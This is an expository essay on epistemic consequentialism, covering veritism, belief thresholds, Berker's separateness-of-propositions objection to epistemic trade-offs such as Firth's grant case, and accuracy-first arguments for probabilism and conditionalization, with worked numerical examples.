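# Epistemic consequentialism and trade-offs that sacrifice some truths for others

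## What is epistemic consequentialism, and what is an epistemic trade-off?

Epistemic consequentialism is the view that what people ought to believe depends on what promotes epistemic goods, above all true or accurate belief. ("Epistemic" means having to do with knowledge and belief.) The view is modelled on consequentialism in ethics, which holds that an action is right or wrong because of the good or bad it brings about. Selim Berker (2013) argues against the view in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*. He prefers to call it "epistemic teleology", after the Greek word for an end or goal, because the more common name might suggest that a belief is justified whenever it makes the believer happy or rich. The philosophers in this debate count only epistemic results: truths gained, errors avoided and, on some versions of the view, things like understanding.

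Belief, as the term is used here, is all-or-nothing. You can believe that the library is open, disbelieve it (believe that it is closed), or suspend judgment. A credence is a degree of belief, represented by a number between 0 and 1. For example, someone who thinks a coin is fair has a credence of 0.5 that it will land heads. A belief gets things right by being true. It is less obvious how a credence of 0.7 could get anything right, and Horowitz (2026), in *Guesswork*, finds this "somewhat mysterious". The usual answer is that a credence is more accurate the closer it is to the truth value, which is 1 for a true proposition and 0 for a false one. If it rains, a credence of 0.8 in rain was more accurate than a credence of 0.6.

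A justified or rational belief is one that a person may or should hold as a matter of good thinking, and it can still be false. For example, someone who reads a misprinted railway timetable has a justified false belief about the next train. An unjustified belief can also turn out to be true, as when someone feels sure that her lottery ticket will win and it does.

### The good, the right and the three parts of the theory

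Moral philosophers distinguish the good, which is what is worth having or bringing about, from the right, which is what one ought to do. Consequentialists explain the right in terms of the good. The standard example is hedonistic utilitarianism, the theory of Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill. On this view, only pleasure is good for its own sake and only pain is bad for its own sake. An action is right if no available alternative would bring about a larger balance of pleasure over pain. Philosophers agree that this theory is consequentialist, although they have never agreed on exactly what makes a theory consequentialist, as Jeffrey Dunn notes in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism*.

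Berker divides such theories into three components. The first is a theory of final value, which lists what is good or bad for its own sake. The second is a theory of overall value, which ranks acts, beliefs or rules by how well they promote final value. The third is a deontic theory, which turns the ranking into verdicts such as "right", "wrong", "justified" and "unjustified". The deontic theory may be maximising, so that only the top-ranked option gets a favourable verdict, or satisficing, so that any option above a set threshold does.

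Consequentialists hold that the proper response to something good is to promote it, which means bringing about more of it. A person who values promise-keeping might instead keep her own promises, even when breaking one would lead two other people to keep theirs.

For the first component, most epistemic consequentialists choose veritism, a term from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. According to veritism, true or accurate belief is the only final epistemic good, and false or inaccurate belief the only final epistemic evil. Littlejohn's *The Right in the Good* compares the role of true and false beliefs in veritism to that of units of pleasure and pain in hedonism. Other consequentialists also count wisdom, understanding or coherence as final epistemic goods. Veritism is a claim about the standard for judging beliefs. It doesn't imply that people want every truth, such as the numbers in an old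 phone book, just as hedonism doesn't imply that everyone desires every pleasure.

On the simplest theory built on this foundation, a belief is justified if the belief, together with everything it causes, brings the believer more epistemic value than any alternative would. Dunn explains in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy that such a theory can justify a false belief. A false belief can affect which other beliefs a person goes on to form, and if enough of those are true, it may bring more epistemic value than the true one. Dunn is responding to the philosopher Stephen Maitzen, who argued in 1995 that the goal of maximising truth would make every true belief justified and every false belief unjustified. Dunn adds that nobody has defended a theory this crude. It is still useful because it shows, in its simplest form, the feature that critics attack.

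This simple theory is direct because it evaluates each belief by that belief's own results. An indirect theory evaluates rules or processes by their results, and beliefs by those rules or processes. Rule utilitarians do the same in ethics when they condemn a helpful lie because it breaks a rule whose general acceptance does good. The best-known indirect theory in epistemology is Goldman's process reliabilism, on which a belief is justified if the type of process that produced it yields a high enough share of true beliefs. Eyesight in good light presumably does, unlike guesswork.

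| | Hedonistic utilitarianism | Simple veritist theory (direct) | Process reliabilism (indirect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final value | Pleasure is good, pain is bad | True belief is good, false belief is bad | True belief is good, false belief is bad |
| Ranking | Acts, by the balance of pleasure over pain | Beliefs, by the truth and error in them and in what they cause | Processes, by their share of true beliefs |
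| Verdict | An act is right if no available act ranks higher | A belief is justified if it ranks above every alternative | A belief is justified if its process scores above a threshold |

### Gaining truth and avoiding error

Veritism counts true belief as good and false belief as bad, and it needs both values. The point goes back to the American philosopher and psychologist William James. In *The Will to Believe*, James was answering the mathematician W. K. Clifford, who had claimed that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. James held that "Believe truth!" and "Shun error" are two separate laws, and that a person who follows one may neglect the other.

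A veritist has to value both gaining truth and avoiding error, and decide how much weight to give each. If gaining truth were the only goal, the best policy would be to believe every proposition and its negation, because you would then believe every truth, and the equal number of falsehoods wouldn't matter. If avoiding error were the only goal, you could score perfectly by believing nothing. Neither policy looks much like inquiry. James thought that temperament settles the weighting, and his own temperament was bold. He compared Clifford to a general who tells his soldiers to keep out of battle forever rather than risk a single wound.

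The weighing has a precise consequence. Let a true belief be worth R (for right), let a false belief cost W (for wrong), and let suspending judgment be worth 0. If your credence in a proposition is c, then by your own lights believing it has a chance c of earning R and a chance 1 − c of costing W. Its expected value is

cR − (1 − c)W.

Believing beats suspending when this is greater than 0, that is, when cR + cW is greater than W, and therefore when

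c > W/(R + W).

With R = 1 and W = 3, the threshold is 0.75. At a credence of 0.8, belief has an expected value of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so you should believe. At 0.7, the expected value is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so you should not. By the same reasoning about the negation, you should disbelieve the proposition when your credence is below R/(R + W), here 0.25, and suspend judgment between the two thresholds. Dorst, in *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy*, derives the threshold for belief in a different notation and credits Kenny Easwaran with the first proof. Dorst and *Jamesian epistemology formalised* (2015), a post on a blog for mathematical philosophy, both use the example of a milder penalty, W = 2, which lowers the threshold to 2/3. A harsher penalty raises it. With W = 99, you need a credence above 0.99, and as W grows without limit, you come closer to believing only what you are certain of.

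Boldness also has a limit. Dorst imagines someone wondering how a fair coin will land. If being right counted for more than being wrong, say R = 3 and W = 1, she would do well to believe both that it will land heads and that it will land tails. One belief would be true and the other false, for a guaranteed net score of 2. That is absurd, so W should exceed R. W could still be slightly or vastly larger than R, but this rules out the most reckless temperaments that James's remarks seem to allow. Scoring rules play the same role for credences that R and W play for all-or-nothing belief.

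### Giving up one truth for others

The threshold accounts only for whether the belief itself is true. Beliefs also have effects, and a consequentialist who counts those effects will face trade-offs. In an epistemic trade-off, someone gives up accuracy about one proposition to gain more accuracy about others.

An example adapted from one of Dunn's in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy involves three true propositions, p, q and r, with R = 1 and W = 3 still. A woman believes p, that she is an excellent judge of character, and has plenty of evidence for it. This belief makes her overconfident about everything else, so she misreads the evidence on two unrelated matters and disbelieves both q and r. Her total is 1 − 3 − 3 = −5. If she suspended judgment about p, she would lose her overconfidence, read the other evidence properly and believe q and r, for a total of 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. On the simple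 theory she is therefore not justified in believing p, although p is true and her evidence for it is excellent. That seems wrong, because the effect on her opinions about q and r appears to have no bearing on whether she is justified in believing p.

Trade-offs can also favour believing a falsehood. Replacing a true belief with its false negation loses 1 for the truth and another 3 for the falsehood. Four new truths elsewhere would exactly offset this, and five would leave the believer better off. In the case that critics discuss most, an atheist scientist must come to believe in God to win a research grant that would lead to a great many truths. A larger W only raises the number of truths needed. An infinite W would remove the problem, but as Berker observes, it would also abandon the reason for having two goals.

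One belief doesn't have to cause the others, either. Berker describes a person who faces a paradox made up of three equally plausible propositions and knows that exactly one is false. She gives up trying to work out which and goes back to believing all three. If truth and error weigh the same, she gets two truths for one falsehood and does better than someone who suspends judgment. At W = 3 she does worse (2 − 3 = −1), but with five propositions and one falsehood she does better again (4 − 3 = 1). The threshold gives the same results, because her credence in each proposition is 2/3 in the first case and 4/5 in the second. Berker thinks she ought to suspend judgment until she can tell which proposition is the weakest. It is less clear that she sacrifices anything here, though, because in the version with five propositions each belief clears the threshold by itself and she holds none of them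 for the sake of the rest.

All these cases have a structure familiar from ethics. In Judith Jarvis Thomson's example, a surgeon has five patients who will each die without a different organ, and a healthy patient whose organs would save all five. If only the total good matters, the surgeon should kill the one to save the five, which nearly everyone finds monstrous. Critics of utilitarianism say that it ignores the separateness of persons, by which they mean that a gain to one person does not simply cancel a harm to another. Berker proposes a parallel principle, the separateness of propositions, according to which whether a belief is justified never depends on benefits to beliefs about other propositions.

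The parallel is imperfect because the healthy patient would die, whereas a proposition is not harmed when somebody stops believing it. Also, hardly anyone in ethics rejects all trade-offs. Sharadin, in *Epistemic Consequentialism*, points out that a complete ban would forbid giving one person a mild headache to save five billion lives. Berker allows some trade-offs between persons but none between propositions, so his epistemic principle is stricter than the ethical one it is modeled on and needs its own support.

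### Where the debate came from

Roderick Firth gave the original version of the grant case in work from 1978 and 1981. Goldman proposed reliabilism in 1979, and in 1986 he openly described his standard for rules of justification as consequentialist. A second line of work began with Joyce's *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998), which argues from the value of accuracy that credences ought to obey the laws of probability. Siscoe's *Accuracy Across Doxastic Attitudes* describes how a research programme on credences grew out of that article and how philosophers have recently extended it to full belief. In 2013 Hilary Greaves raised the trade-off problem against this programme, and Berker raised it against nearly everyone. He counted as consequentialists Goldman, Laurence BonJour and Richard Foley, even though BonJour and Foley oppose reliabilism and tie justification to what a believer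 can tell by reflection.

Two arguments help explain why so many rivals share the view. Littlejohn, who rejects it, borrows Philippa Foot's explanation of the appeal of consequentialism in ethics, which is that it seems irrational to prefer a lesser good to a greater one. If true belief is the good in question, it seems odd that a step leading to more of it could be irrational. The view also promises to explain why evidence matters. A veritist can say that beliefs which follow the evidence are likely to be true, while an opponent may have to treat the duty to respect evidence as a brute fact. BonJour wrote that justification which did not lead towards truth would be "of dubious worth". But this second argument does not support the full theory. Even if people should follow their evidence because doing so usually leads to truth, it does not follow that they should ignore their evidence whenever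 ignoring it would lead to more truth.

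## Can the rules of rational belief be derived from accuracy alone?

Most people who write about evidence accept that credences should obey the laws of probability, that new information should change them in a particular way, and that someone who knows a coin has a 70% chance of landing heads should have a credence of 0.7 in heads. Accuracy-first epistemology is an attempt to derive all these rules from the single idea that credences are better the closer they are to the truth. If the attempt worked, a veritist could explain the duty to respect evidence without assuming it.

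*Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2011) sets out the three steps of these arguments. A philosopher chooses a measure of accuracy, chooses a decision rule (a rule for picking among options according to their value), and proves a theorem. The theorem shows that anyone who applies the decision rule to credences, with accuracy as the value, will obey a particular rule of rational belief. The threshold for belief, W/(R + W), came from an argument of this kind, with R and W as the measure and "maximise expected value" as the decision rule. Credences need a finer measure because they can miss the truth by a little or by a lot.

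### Measuring accuracy

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is a penalty, so lower is better. The penalty for a credence of x in a proposition is (1 − x)² if the proposition is true and x² if it is false. For example, the penalty for a credence of 0.8 in rain is 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry. For several propositions, you add up the penalties.

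The Brier score is strictly proper, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose your credence in rain is p, and you wonder whether some other number x would be more accurate. By your own lights the chance of rain is p, so the expected penalty for x is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = x² − 2px + p = (x − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on x. The term (x − p)² is zero when x = p and positive otherwise, so you expect a lower penalty from your own credence than from any other number. With p = 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.21 for staying at 0.7, 0.22 for moving to 0.6 and 0.30 for moving to 1.

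It might seem more natural to use the plain distance from the truth, without squaring it. Goldman did this in *Knowledge in a Social World* (1999), where he compared legal systems and other social practices by the accuracy of the beliefs they lead to. He gave a credence of x in a true proposition the value x. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this linear measure is not proper. The expected penalty for x is now

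p(1 − x) + (1 − p)x = p + (1 − 2p)x.

If p is above 0.5, the number multiplying x is negative, so the expected penalty falls as x rises and is lowest at x = 1. If p is below 0.5, the expected penalty is lowest at x = 0. Someone with a credence of 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.42 if she keeps that credence and 0.30 if she becomes certain. The linear measure therefore rewards people for rounding their opinions to certainty, although they have learned nothing.

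### Why obey the laws of probability?

The laws of probability require that credences lie between 0 and 1, that a logical truth gets credence 1, and that the credence in "A or B" is the sum of the credences in A and in B if A and B can't both be true. Philosophers call credences that obey these laws coherent. Probabilism is the thesis that rational credences are coherent.

An older defence of probabilism appealed to money. In a version by Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, a miser receives a dollar, states a number for each of several propositions, and pays back a Brier penalty (averaged over the propositions) once the truth is known. If she states 0.6 for X and 0.2 for not-X, she pays 10 cents if X is true and 50 cents if it is false. Stating 0.7 and 0.3 would have saved her a cent either way. Joyce, in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, replied that wasting money is a practical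 failing and doesn't yet show anything wrong with how her opinions fit the world. He kept the mathematics but made the penalty a measure of inaccuracy. He therefore had to show that it really does measure inaccuracy, which de Finetti and Savage did not have to do, because a miser will try to reduce any fine, while someone who cares about the truth has no reason to reduce a penalty that doesn't measure inaccuracy.

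Here is the argument at work. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.8 in q and 0.3 in not-q. These add up to 1.1, so they are incoherent. Compare them with 0.75 and 0.25:

| | Penalty if q is true | Penalty if q is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 in q, 0.3 in not-q | 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13 | 0.64 + 0.49 = 1.13 |
| 0.75 in q, 0.25 in not-q | 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125 | 0.5625 + 0.5625 = 1.125 |

The coherent pair is more accurate however things turn out, so it accuracy-dominates the incoherent pair. The decision rule is that you shouldn't choose an option when another is sure to be better. This rule is weak and doesn't require an expected value. Joyce thought this was essential, because expectations only make proper sense for people whose credences are already coherent. An argument for coherence that started from the rule that everyone should maximise expected accuracy would therefore be circular.

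The repair itself involves a small trade-off. If q is true, moving from 0.8 to 0.75 makes the credence in q less accurate, but the improvement in the credence in not-q outweighs the loss. If q is false, the credence in not-q becomes less accurate instead. The argument therefore adds up gains and losses across propositions, which Berker's separateness of propositions seems to forbid. A defender can answer that q and not-q are the same question, so the repair doesn't sacrifice accuracy on one subject for accuracy on another.

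Both columns of the table show the same improvement, 0.005, for a geometric reason. Each pair of credences can be plotted as a point in a square, with the credence in q on the horizontal axis and the credence in not-q on the vertical axis. The perfect credences are at the corner (1, 0) if q is true and at (0, 1) if q is false. The summed penalty is the squared distance from the plotted point to the correct corner. The coherent credences are exactly the points on the straight line between the two corners. The perpendicular from (0.8, 0.3) to that line meets it at (0.75, 0.25). The old point, the new point and either corner form a right-angled triangle, whose longest side runs from the old point to the corner. By Pythagoras, the old penalty equals the new one plus the squared length of the perpendicular, which is 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005.

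The same reasoning works with more propositions. If exactly one of three propositions is true, there are three perfect points in three-dimensional space, and the coherent credences fill the flat triangle between them. In general, coherent credences are weighted averages of the perfect points and form a shape without dents or holes. Moving from any point outside such a shape to the nearest point in it brings you closer to every corner. So for every incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent one that is sure to be more accurate.

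The argument also needs the converse claim that coherent credences are never dominated. If they were dominated too, being dominated would not be a special objection to incoherent credences. Under a strictly proper measure of accuracy, someone with coherent credences expects them to be more accurate than any alternative, which would be impossible if some alternative were at least as accurate in every case.

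Joyce proved in 1998 that incoherent credences are dominated on every measure of accuracy that satisfies a list of axioms. A decade later, in *Accuracy and Coherence*, he conceded that some of the axioms lacked good support, that they were stronger than he needed, and that he had not adequately defended the converse, that coherent credences are never dominated. He now required every acceptable measure to satisfy this converse, and gave an argument for the requirement. (The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits him with proving the converse in 2009, but the requirement already contains it.) Later mathematicians and philosophers have proved both claims for every strictly proper measure on which a small change in credence makes only a small change in the score. Their theorems assume that your credences don't affect whether the propositions are true, and the argument can fail where they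 do.

### Learning, and looking for something to learn

Probabilism constrains credences at one time. The standard rule for changing them is conditionalization. Under this rule, when you learn E and nothing more, your new credence in a proposition should equal your old credence in it given E. That conditional credence is your old credence that the proposition and E are both true, divided by your old credence in E.

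Suppose a geologist has a credence of 0.5 that there is oil under a field. She is about to run a test that comes out positive 80% of the time when there is oil and 20% of the time when there isn't. She therefore has a credence of 0.4 in "oil and a positive result" and 0.5 in a positive result overall. Under conditionalization, she should raise her credence in oil to 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 if the result is positive and, by the same reasoning, lower it to 0.2 if the result is negative.

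Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, proved that a person who plans to update in this way expects to be more accurate than with any other plan. The proof applies strict propriety to each possible result separately. Among the cases where the test is positive, the geologist thinks oil is 80% likely, so she expects 0.8 to score best there. Her expected penalty under the plan is 0.16. It would be 0.17 under a bolder plan of going to 0.9 or 0.1, or a more timid plan of going to 0.7 or 0.3.

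This argument is about plans. It assumes that she knows the possible test results in advance, that exactly one will occur, and that she will learn which. It doesn't explain why she should stick to the plan once the result is in. *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II* (Leitgeb and Pettigrew, 2009) derived the rule for that later moment as well. There, she uses her old credences to find the new ones with the lowest expected inaccuracy, counting only the possibilities that the evidence has left open. *An Accuracy‐Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*, by Ray Briggs and Richard Pettigrew, later gave a proof that doesn't use expectations. It adds the accuracy of her credences before the test to the accuracy of those she plans to have afterwards, and shows that anyone who plans to break the rule could have had different starting credences and a different plan with a better total in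 every case.

She should expect the test to lower her penalty, even though the result could be misleading. If she skips the test and stays at 0.5, her penalty is certain to be 0.25. If she runs it, she thinks there is an 80% chance that her penalty will be 0.04. She thinks there is a 20% chance that the result will mislead her, leaving her at 0.8 when there is no oil or at 0.2 when there is, for a penalty of 0.64. Her expected penalty from running the test is therefore 0.032 + 0.128 = 0.16.

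The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that if information is free and you choose by expected value, looking at it first never makes your decisions worse in expectation. Graham Oddie showed in 1997 that the same holds for accuracy alone, if you measure accuracy with a proper score and update by conditionalization. If the score is strictly proper, looking improves your expected accuracy whenever the result has some chance of changing your credences. This is because, whatever the result, you will then expect your new credence to be at least as accurate as your old one. The theorem fails for people who give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and Catrin Campbell-Moore and Bernhard Salow have shown that accuracy can require such people to turn down free evidence.

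Running a test, though, is an action rather than a credence. The arguments for coherence compare sets of credences by their own accuracy and ignore the results of holding them. Greaves objected to the programme on these grounds in 2013, and her warning applies to the free-evidence theorems. A theory that judges only credences gives no grounds for criticising someone who never looks for evidence, since that person could be perfectly coherent and ready to conditionalize on any evidence while making sure that none arrived. Criticising that person requires judging actions by the accuracy they lead to, which makes it harder to explain why the effects of a belief on other beliefs shouldn't count as well.

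### Why measure accuracy this way?

All of these results depend on excluding measures like Goldman's. Suppose that one of three runners will win a race and you give each a credence of 1/3. On the linear measure, your total penalty is 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3, whoever wins. If you instead gave each runner a credence of 0, and so were certain that each would lose, your penalty would be only 1. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* points out, incoherent credences here dominate coherent ones. The Brier score gives the coherent credences the lower penalty, 2/3 rather than 1. Its users therefore need a reason to prefer it other than that it gives the result they want.

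One of Joyce's 1998 axioms was meant to provide such a reason. He held that if two different sets of credences are equally inaccurate, the set halfway between them must be more accurate than either, because "extremism in the pursuit of accuracy is no virtue". Suppose q is true, and compare credences of 1 in q and 0.4 in not-q with credences of 0.6 and 0. On the linear measure, both pairs have an inaccuracy of 0.4, and so does the midpoint of 0.8 and 0.2, which violates the axiom. On the Brier score, each pair scores 0.16 and the midpoint only 0.08. But Maher, in *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism*, argued that Joyce's reasoning for the axiom is invalid. A dislike of extremism shows at most that the midpoint shouldn't be less accurate. The linear measure satisfies that weaker condition, and Maher showed that the theorem fails without the stronger axiom.

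David Lewis offers a different argument. If you trusted a method that rated a rival as more accurate than itself, you would have to switch to the rival. By the same reasoning, you shouldn't hold credences that lead you to expect other credences to be more accurate. Blackwell and Drucker (2017), in *When Propriety Is Improper*, accept this but deny that it makes proper measures compulsory. They think it rules out only certain combinations of credences and accuracy measures. Someone who has a credence of 0.7 and cares about accuracy in the linear way can avoid the problem by changing what she cares about or by moving her credence to 1. Moving to 1 without new evidence looks absurd, but a philosopher who rejects the linear measure for that reason is relying on the principle that credences should follow the evidence, which the programme was meant to derive from accuracy.

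Joyce's 2009 argument tries to close the gap. He argues that any coherent credences could match the objective chances. If you knew that they did, they would be the only rational ones to have, and an acceptable measure shouldn't give you a reason to abandon uniquely rational credences. Blackwell and Drucker reply that some coherent credences could never be rational. The laws of probability allow you to be certain that the chance of rain is 1 and also certain that it won't rain, or to be certain that nobody has any beliefs. They add that the chance that Lincoln was assassinated is now 1, so nobody could arrive at a credence of 0.6 in it by learning the chances. This last example is a weaker objection to proper measures themselves, because patchy historical evidence can easily make 0.6 reasonable, but it shows that the argument from known chances doesn't work in every case.

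Robbie Williams and Pettigrew start instead from Frank Ramsey's remark that if someone always thinks the same way about yellow toadstools, his best degree of belief that a given one is unwholesome is the proportion that are unwholesome. Suppose you must have the same credence, x, in three propositions, two of which are true. The Brier penalty, 2(1 − x)² + x², is lowest at x = 2/3, the proportion that are true. The linear penalty, 2(1 − x) + x, is lowest at x = 1. Williams and Pettigrew prove that a measure that adds up separate scores and changes smoothly passes this test only if it is strictly proper. This seems the best available reason to require strict propriety, since it relies on how credences should match frequencies and not on what people expect of their own credences. Someone who valued accuracy in the linear way could still reject the test.

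Blackwell and Drucker also offer a counterexample to propriety. A woman intends to conditionalize but slips and ends up with the wrong credence. She notices and sensibly switches to the credence she should have had. But under a strictly proper scoring rule, she expects her mistaken credence to be the most accurate, so the switch counts as irrational. The obvious reply is that noticing the slip is new evidence, on which she can conditionalize. Blackwell and Drucker respond that this works only if she already had credences about what to think after such a slip, and she may never have considered the matter. Real people may indeed lack such credences, but that is a limitation of conditionalization as much as of the scoring rule.

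Another difficulty is that adding up penalties favours people with fewer opinions. With credences of 0.5 in heads and 0.5 in tails, your total penalty is 0.5, but it would fall to 0.25 if you stopped having any opinion about tails. Averaging doesn't help, because someone whose only opinion was a credence of 1 in a single logical truth would then have a perfect score. Jennifer Carr, who began the study of this problem, noticed that it resembles disputes in ethics about whether a larger population is better than a smaller, happier one. The standard theorems avoid the problem by comparing only credences about the same propositions, so they don't provide a way to weigh accuracy on the questions you have now against truths about questions you haven't yet considered.

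### Where does the evidence come in?

Coherence is a weak requirement. Someone can be coherent and nearly certain that the Moon is made of cheese. To rule out such opinions, defenders of the programme keep accuracy as the only value and change the decision rule. Pettigrew has done more of this work than anyone, and the main results look like this:

| Rule for credences | What it requires | Decision rule used to derive it |
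|---|---|---|
| Probabilism | Obey the laws of probability | Avoid credences that others are sure to beat |
| Conditionalization | Update on what you learn | Maximise expected accuracy |
| Principal Principle | Match the known chances | Avoid credences that others beat in expectation on every possible hypothesis about the chances, given your evidence |
| Principle of Indifference | Spread credence evenly over the open possibilities | Make the worst case as good as possible |

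Meacham, in *Can All-Accuracy Accounts Justify Evidential Norms?*, doubts that these arguments can all be used together. If you know that a biased coin has a 0.7 chance of heads, and heads and tails are the only possibilities left open, the Principal Principle requires a credence of 0.7 in heads. The Principle of Indifference requires 0.5, because the worst possible penalty at 0.5 is 0.25, against 0.49 at 0.7. Both arguments use the same measure of accuracy, but they use different decision rules, and each answer is the best one by its own rule. Pettigrew applies the rule about chances first, which gives the sensible answer, but Meacham points out that this order now needs a justification too.

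Even the accuracy argument for probabilism is less secure when combined with other rules of rational belief. Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson described someone who knows that the chance of heads is 0.7, has no other evidence about the coin, and has credences of 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. These credences are incoherent, so other credences dominate them, meaning that the others are sure to be more accurate however the coin lands. But on the Brier score, none of the dominating credences keeps 0.7 for heads, so they all conflict with what this person knows. Credences of 0.7 and 0.3 would be coherent and match the chances, but if the coin lands tails, their penalty is 0.98, compared with 0.65 for the incoherent pair. Meacham concludes that being dominated should count against credences only if there is nothing wrong with the credences that dominate them. He adds that probabilism can still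 be supported in this example, because the argument for matching the chances already yields coherent credences.

Meacham's other, deeper objection is that a decision rule can bring in concerns besides accuracy. Pettigrew had claimed that if the measure registers only accuracy, any rule derived from it is justified by accuracy alone. Meacham parodies this argument with a decision rule that forbids any credence in God's existence when a higher one is available. Combined with the Brier score, this rule implies that everyone must be certain that God exists, yet nobody would say that the goal of accuracy had established this. The decision rules for updating and for chances both mention the subject's evidence.

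Suppose a woman's credence that her train is late goes from 0.5 to 1. This is reasonable if she has just read a notice on the platform, but not if she has learned nothing. Yet her old credence, her new credence and the truth about the train may be the same in both cases. If we judge the change by the facts, she should believe whatever is true, whether or not she has read the notice. If we judge it by her old credences, we still can't distinguish the cases. If we judge it by the credences she ought to have, we need to know what those are before we can apply the theory. Meacham identifies one way out, which is to define a person's evidence as whatever she is certain of. The two cases would then differ in her credences, but someone who became certain of something through wishful thinking would count as having it as evidence.

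A veritist can fairly say that using evidence is different from valuing it for its own sake. A doctor who cares only about her patients' health still reads their test results. This answers the suspicion that evidence has become a second goal, but it doesn't yet explain, from accuracy alone, why evidence should have the role it has. Greaves and Wallace's theorem partly explains this, since the geologist expects to be more accurate if she follows the test. But that expectation comes from her initial credences. Another equally coherent geologist might start out thinking that positive results indicate dry ground. By the same theorem, she would maximise her expected accuracy by lowering her credence in oil after a positive result.

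## Is it ever justified to believe one falsehood in order to gain many truths?

Veritists think the point of following the evidence is to be accurate, so the difficult cases for them are those in which someone would end up more accurate by ignoring it. The best-known example is Firth's grant case. Berker uses Richard Fumerton's version, in which a scientist has concluded after long, hard thought that God doesn't exist. The only organisation that might fund her research gives grants only to believers, and she lies too badly to convince its review board unless she really believes. With the grant, she would learn many new truths and correct many of her present errors, all on matters of great intellectual importance. Should she believe in God?

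Converting has the higher expected epistemic value. Let a true belief again add R = 1 and a false one subtract W = 3, and suppose her credence that God exists is 0.1. Disbelieving then has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 and believing has one of 0.1 − 2.7 = −2.6, so converting loses her 3.2 on this question. Replacing an old error with the truth gains her 4, so correcting a single error would more than make up for the loss.

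Berker expects nearly everyone to agree that her belief in God would still be unjustified. Earlier philosophers had used such cases only against very crude theories. In *Reply to Goldman* (2015), Berker describes a more ambitious strategy of using the comparison with ethics to find out why Firth's cases work, then building new cases with the same structure against more refined theories.

He traces the trouble to three features that most of these theories share. They derive the overall value of a belief or process from a list of final goods, the goods on the list can conflict, and the theories settle these conflicts by adding up the goods. Veritism has endless possible conflicts because it sets two goals for every proposition, to believe it if it is true and not to believe it if it is false. The scientist fails in her goals about God but achieves a great many others.

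Berker's remedy is the separateness of propositions, a principle that rules out counting her discoveries in favour of her belief in God. It also separates times, so being right about the same proposition next year doesn't count either. He thinks this principle is firmer than the separateness of persons. Because everyone accepts some trade-offs between persons, a utilitarian can argue that we are wrong to reject the rest. Berker thinks no similar argument is available in epistemology, where he calls the principle "nonnegotiable". That is a judgment about cases, and some philosophers do accept the trade-offs, so his position depends heavily on how convincing his other cases are.

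### Two ways to disregard the grant

One response is to count only what a belief constitutes and ignore what it causes. Reading the first page of a book, for example, is part of reading the book, so it helps constitute reading it. The scientist's belief in God helps cause her later discoveries but isn't part of them, so on this view they can't justify the belief.

Berker objects that the restriction is ad hoc, because if true beliefs are good and other things get their value by leading to them, then causing them should count. Reliabilism, the most prominent theory of this kind, can't adopt the restriction, because it is a theory for evaluating processes that cause beliefs.

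Another response comes from Richard Foley, who describes the epistemic goal as "now believing those propositions that are true" and now not believing those that are false. The scientist's discoveries lie in the future, so they don't serve this goal. Some consequentialists in ethics argue in a similar way to explain why you shouldn't commit one murder to prevent five. They say that, from your point of view, a murder you commit is worse than a murder by someone else. This doesn't explain why you shouldn't kill one person now to stop yourself from killing five later, so they add that, from your present point of view, a murder you commit now is worse than one you commit at another time.

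Berker asks why true beliefs should have value today but not tomorrow. He adds that deliberation takes time. Someone who spends ten minutes on a hard question wants to be right at the end, but if her goal were to have a true belief now, she would have to settle the question immediately. Foley could reply that deliberating is an activity, and that the standard for judging a belief needn't also determine how long to think. That seems fair, but his theory then can't explain why anyone should inquire, which was also a difficulty for theories that apply only to credences.

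Foley's restriction may not be enough by itself. Suppose the scientist gets the grant and makes her discoveries. She now has many true beliefs that her belief in God helped to cause. Unless the theory also stops this causal role from counting toward justification, her belief in God might become justified after the fact.

The charge that these restrictions are ad hoc has less force against accuracy-first epistemology. Joyce and Weatherson (2019) say in *Accuracy and the Imps* that its rule is to have now the credences that best track the truth. They do not want to defend becoming less accurate today in order to be more accurate tomorrow. On their view, the question was always which credences are most accurate, not which would be most useful to have. Whether such a theory is still a form of consequentialism is a further question.

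Berker's more important reply is that neither restriction goes far enough. People rarely acquire beliefs one at a time. If a group of beliefs contains one falsehood and many truths, the gains and losses come together, and neither has to cause the other.

### The paradox

His first example is someone who can't solve a paradox and goes back to believing all its propositions. *Tradeoffs, Self-Promotion, and Epistemic Teleology* gives a concrete version. Bruce believes that all his actions have sufficient physiological causes, that he is morally responsible for some of them, and that he isn't responsible for any action with such causes. A friend who is an expert on free will convinces him that exactly one of these beliefs is false. He spends several hours trying to work out which one, gives up, and continues to believe all three.

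Believing all three yields 2R − W, so a high enough W makes it better to suspend judgment. But as Berker points out, a higher W only calls for a longer paradox. With n propositions, exactly one of them false, believing them all yields

(n − 1)R − W,

which is positive when n is greater than 1 + W/R. Even with R = 1 and W = 99, 101 propositions are enough.

The formula also bears out the earlier doubt about whether such a believer sacrifices anything. If the n propositions are equally plausible, Bruce's credence in each is (n − 1)/n. The expected value of believing any one of them, considered alone, is therefore

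((n − 1)/n)R − (1/n)W = ((n − 1)R − W)/n.

This is one nth of the total, so the total is positive only if each belief has a positive expected value. A veritist who looked at one proposition at a time, as Berker's principle requires, would reach the same verdict. The false belief is also not a means to the two true ones. Bruce could hold those without it, but he doesn't know which two they are.

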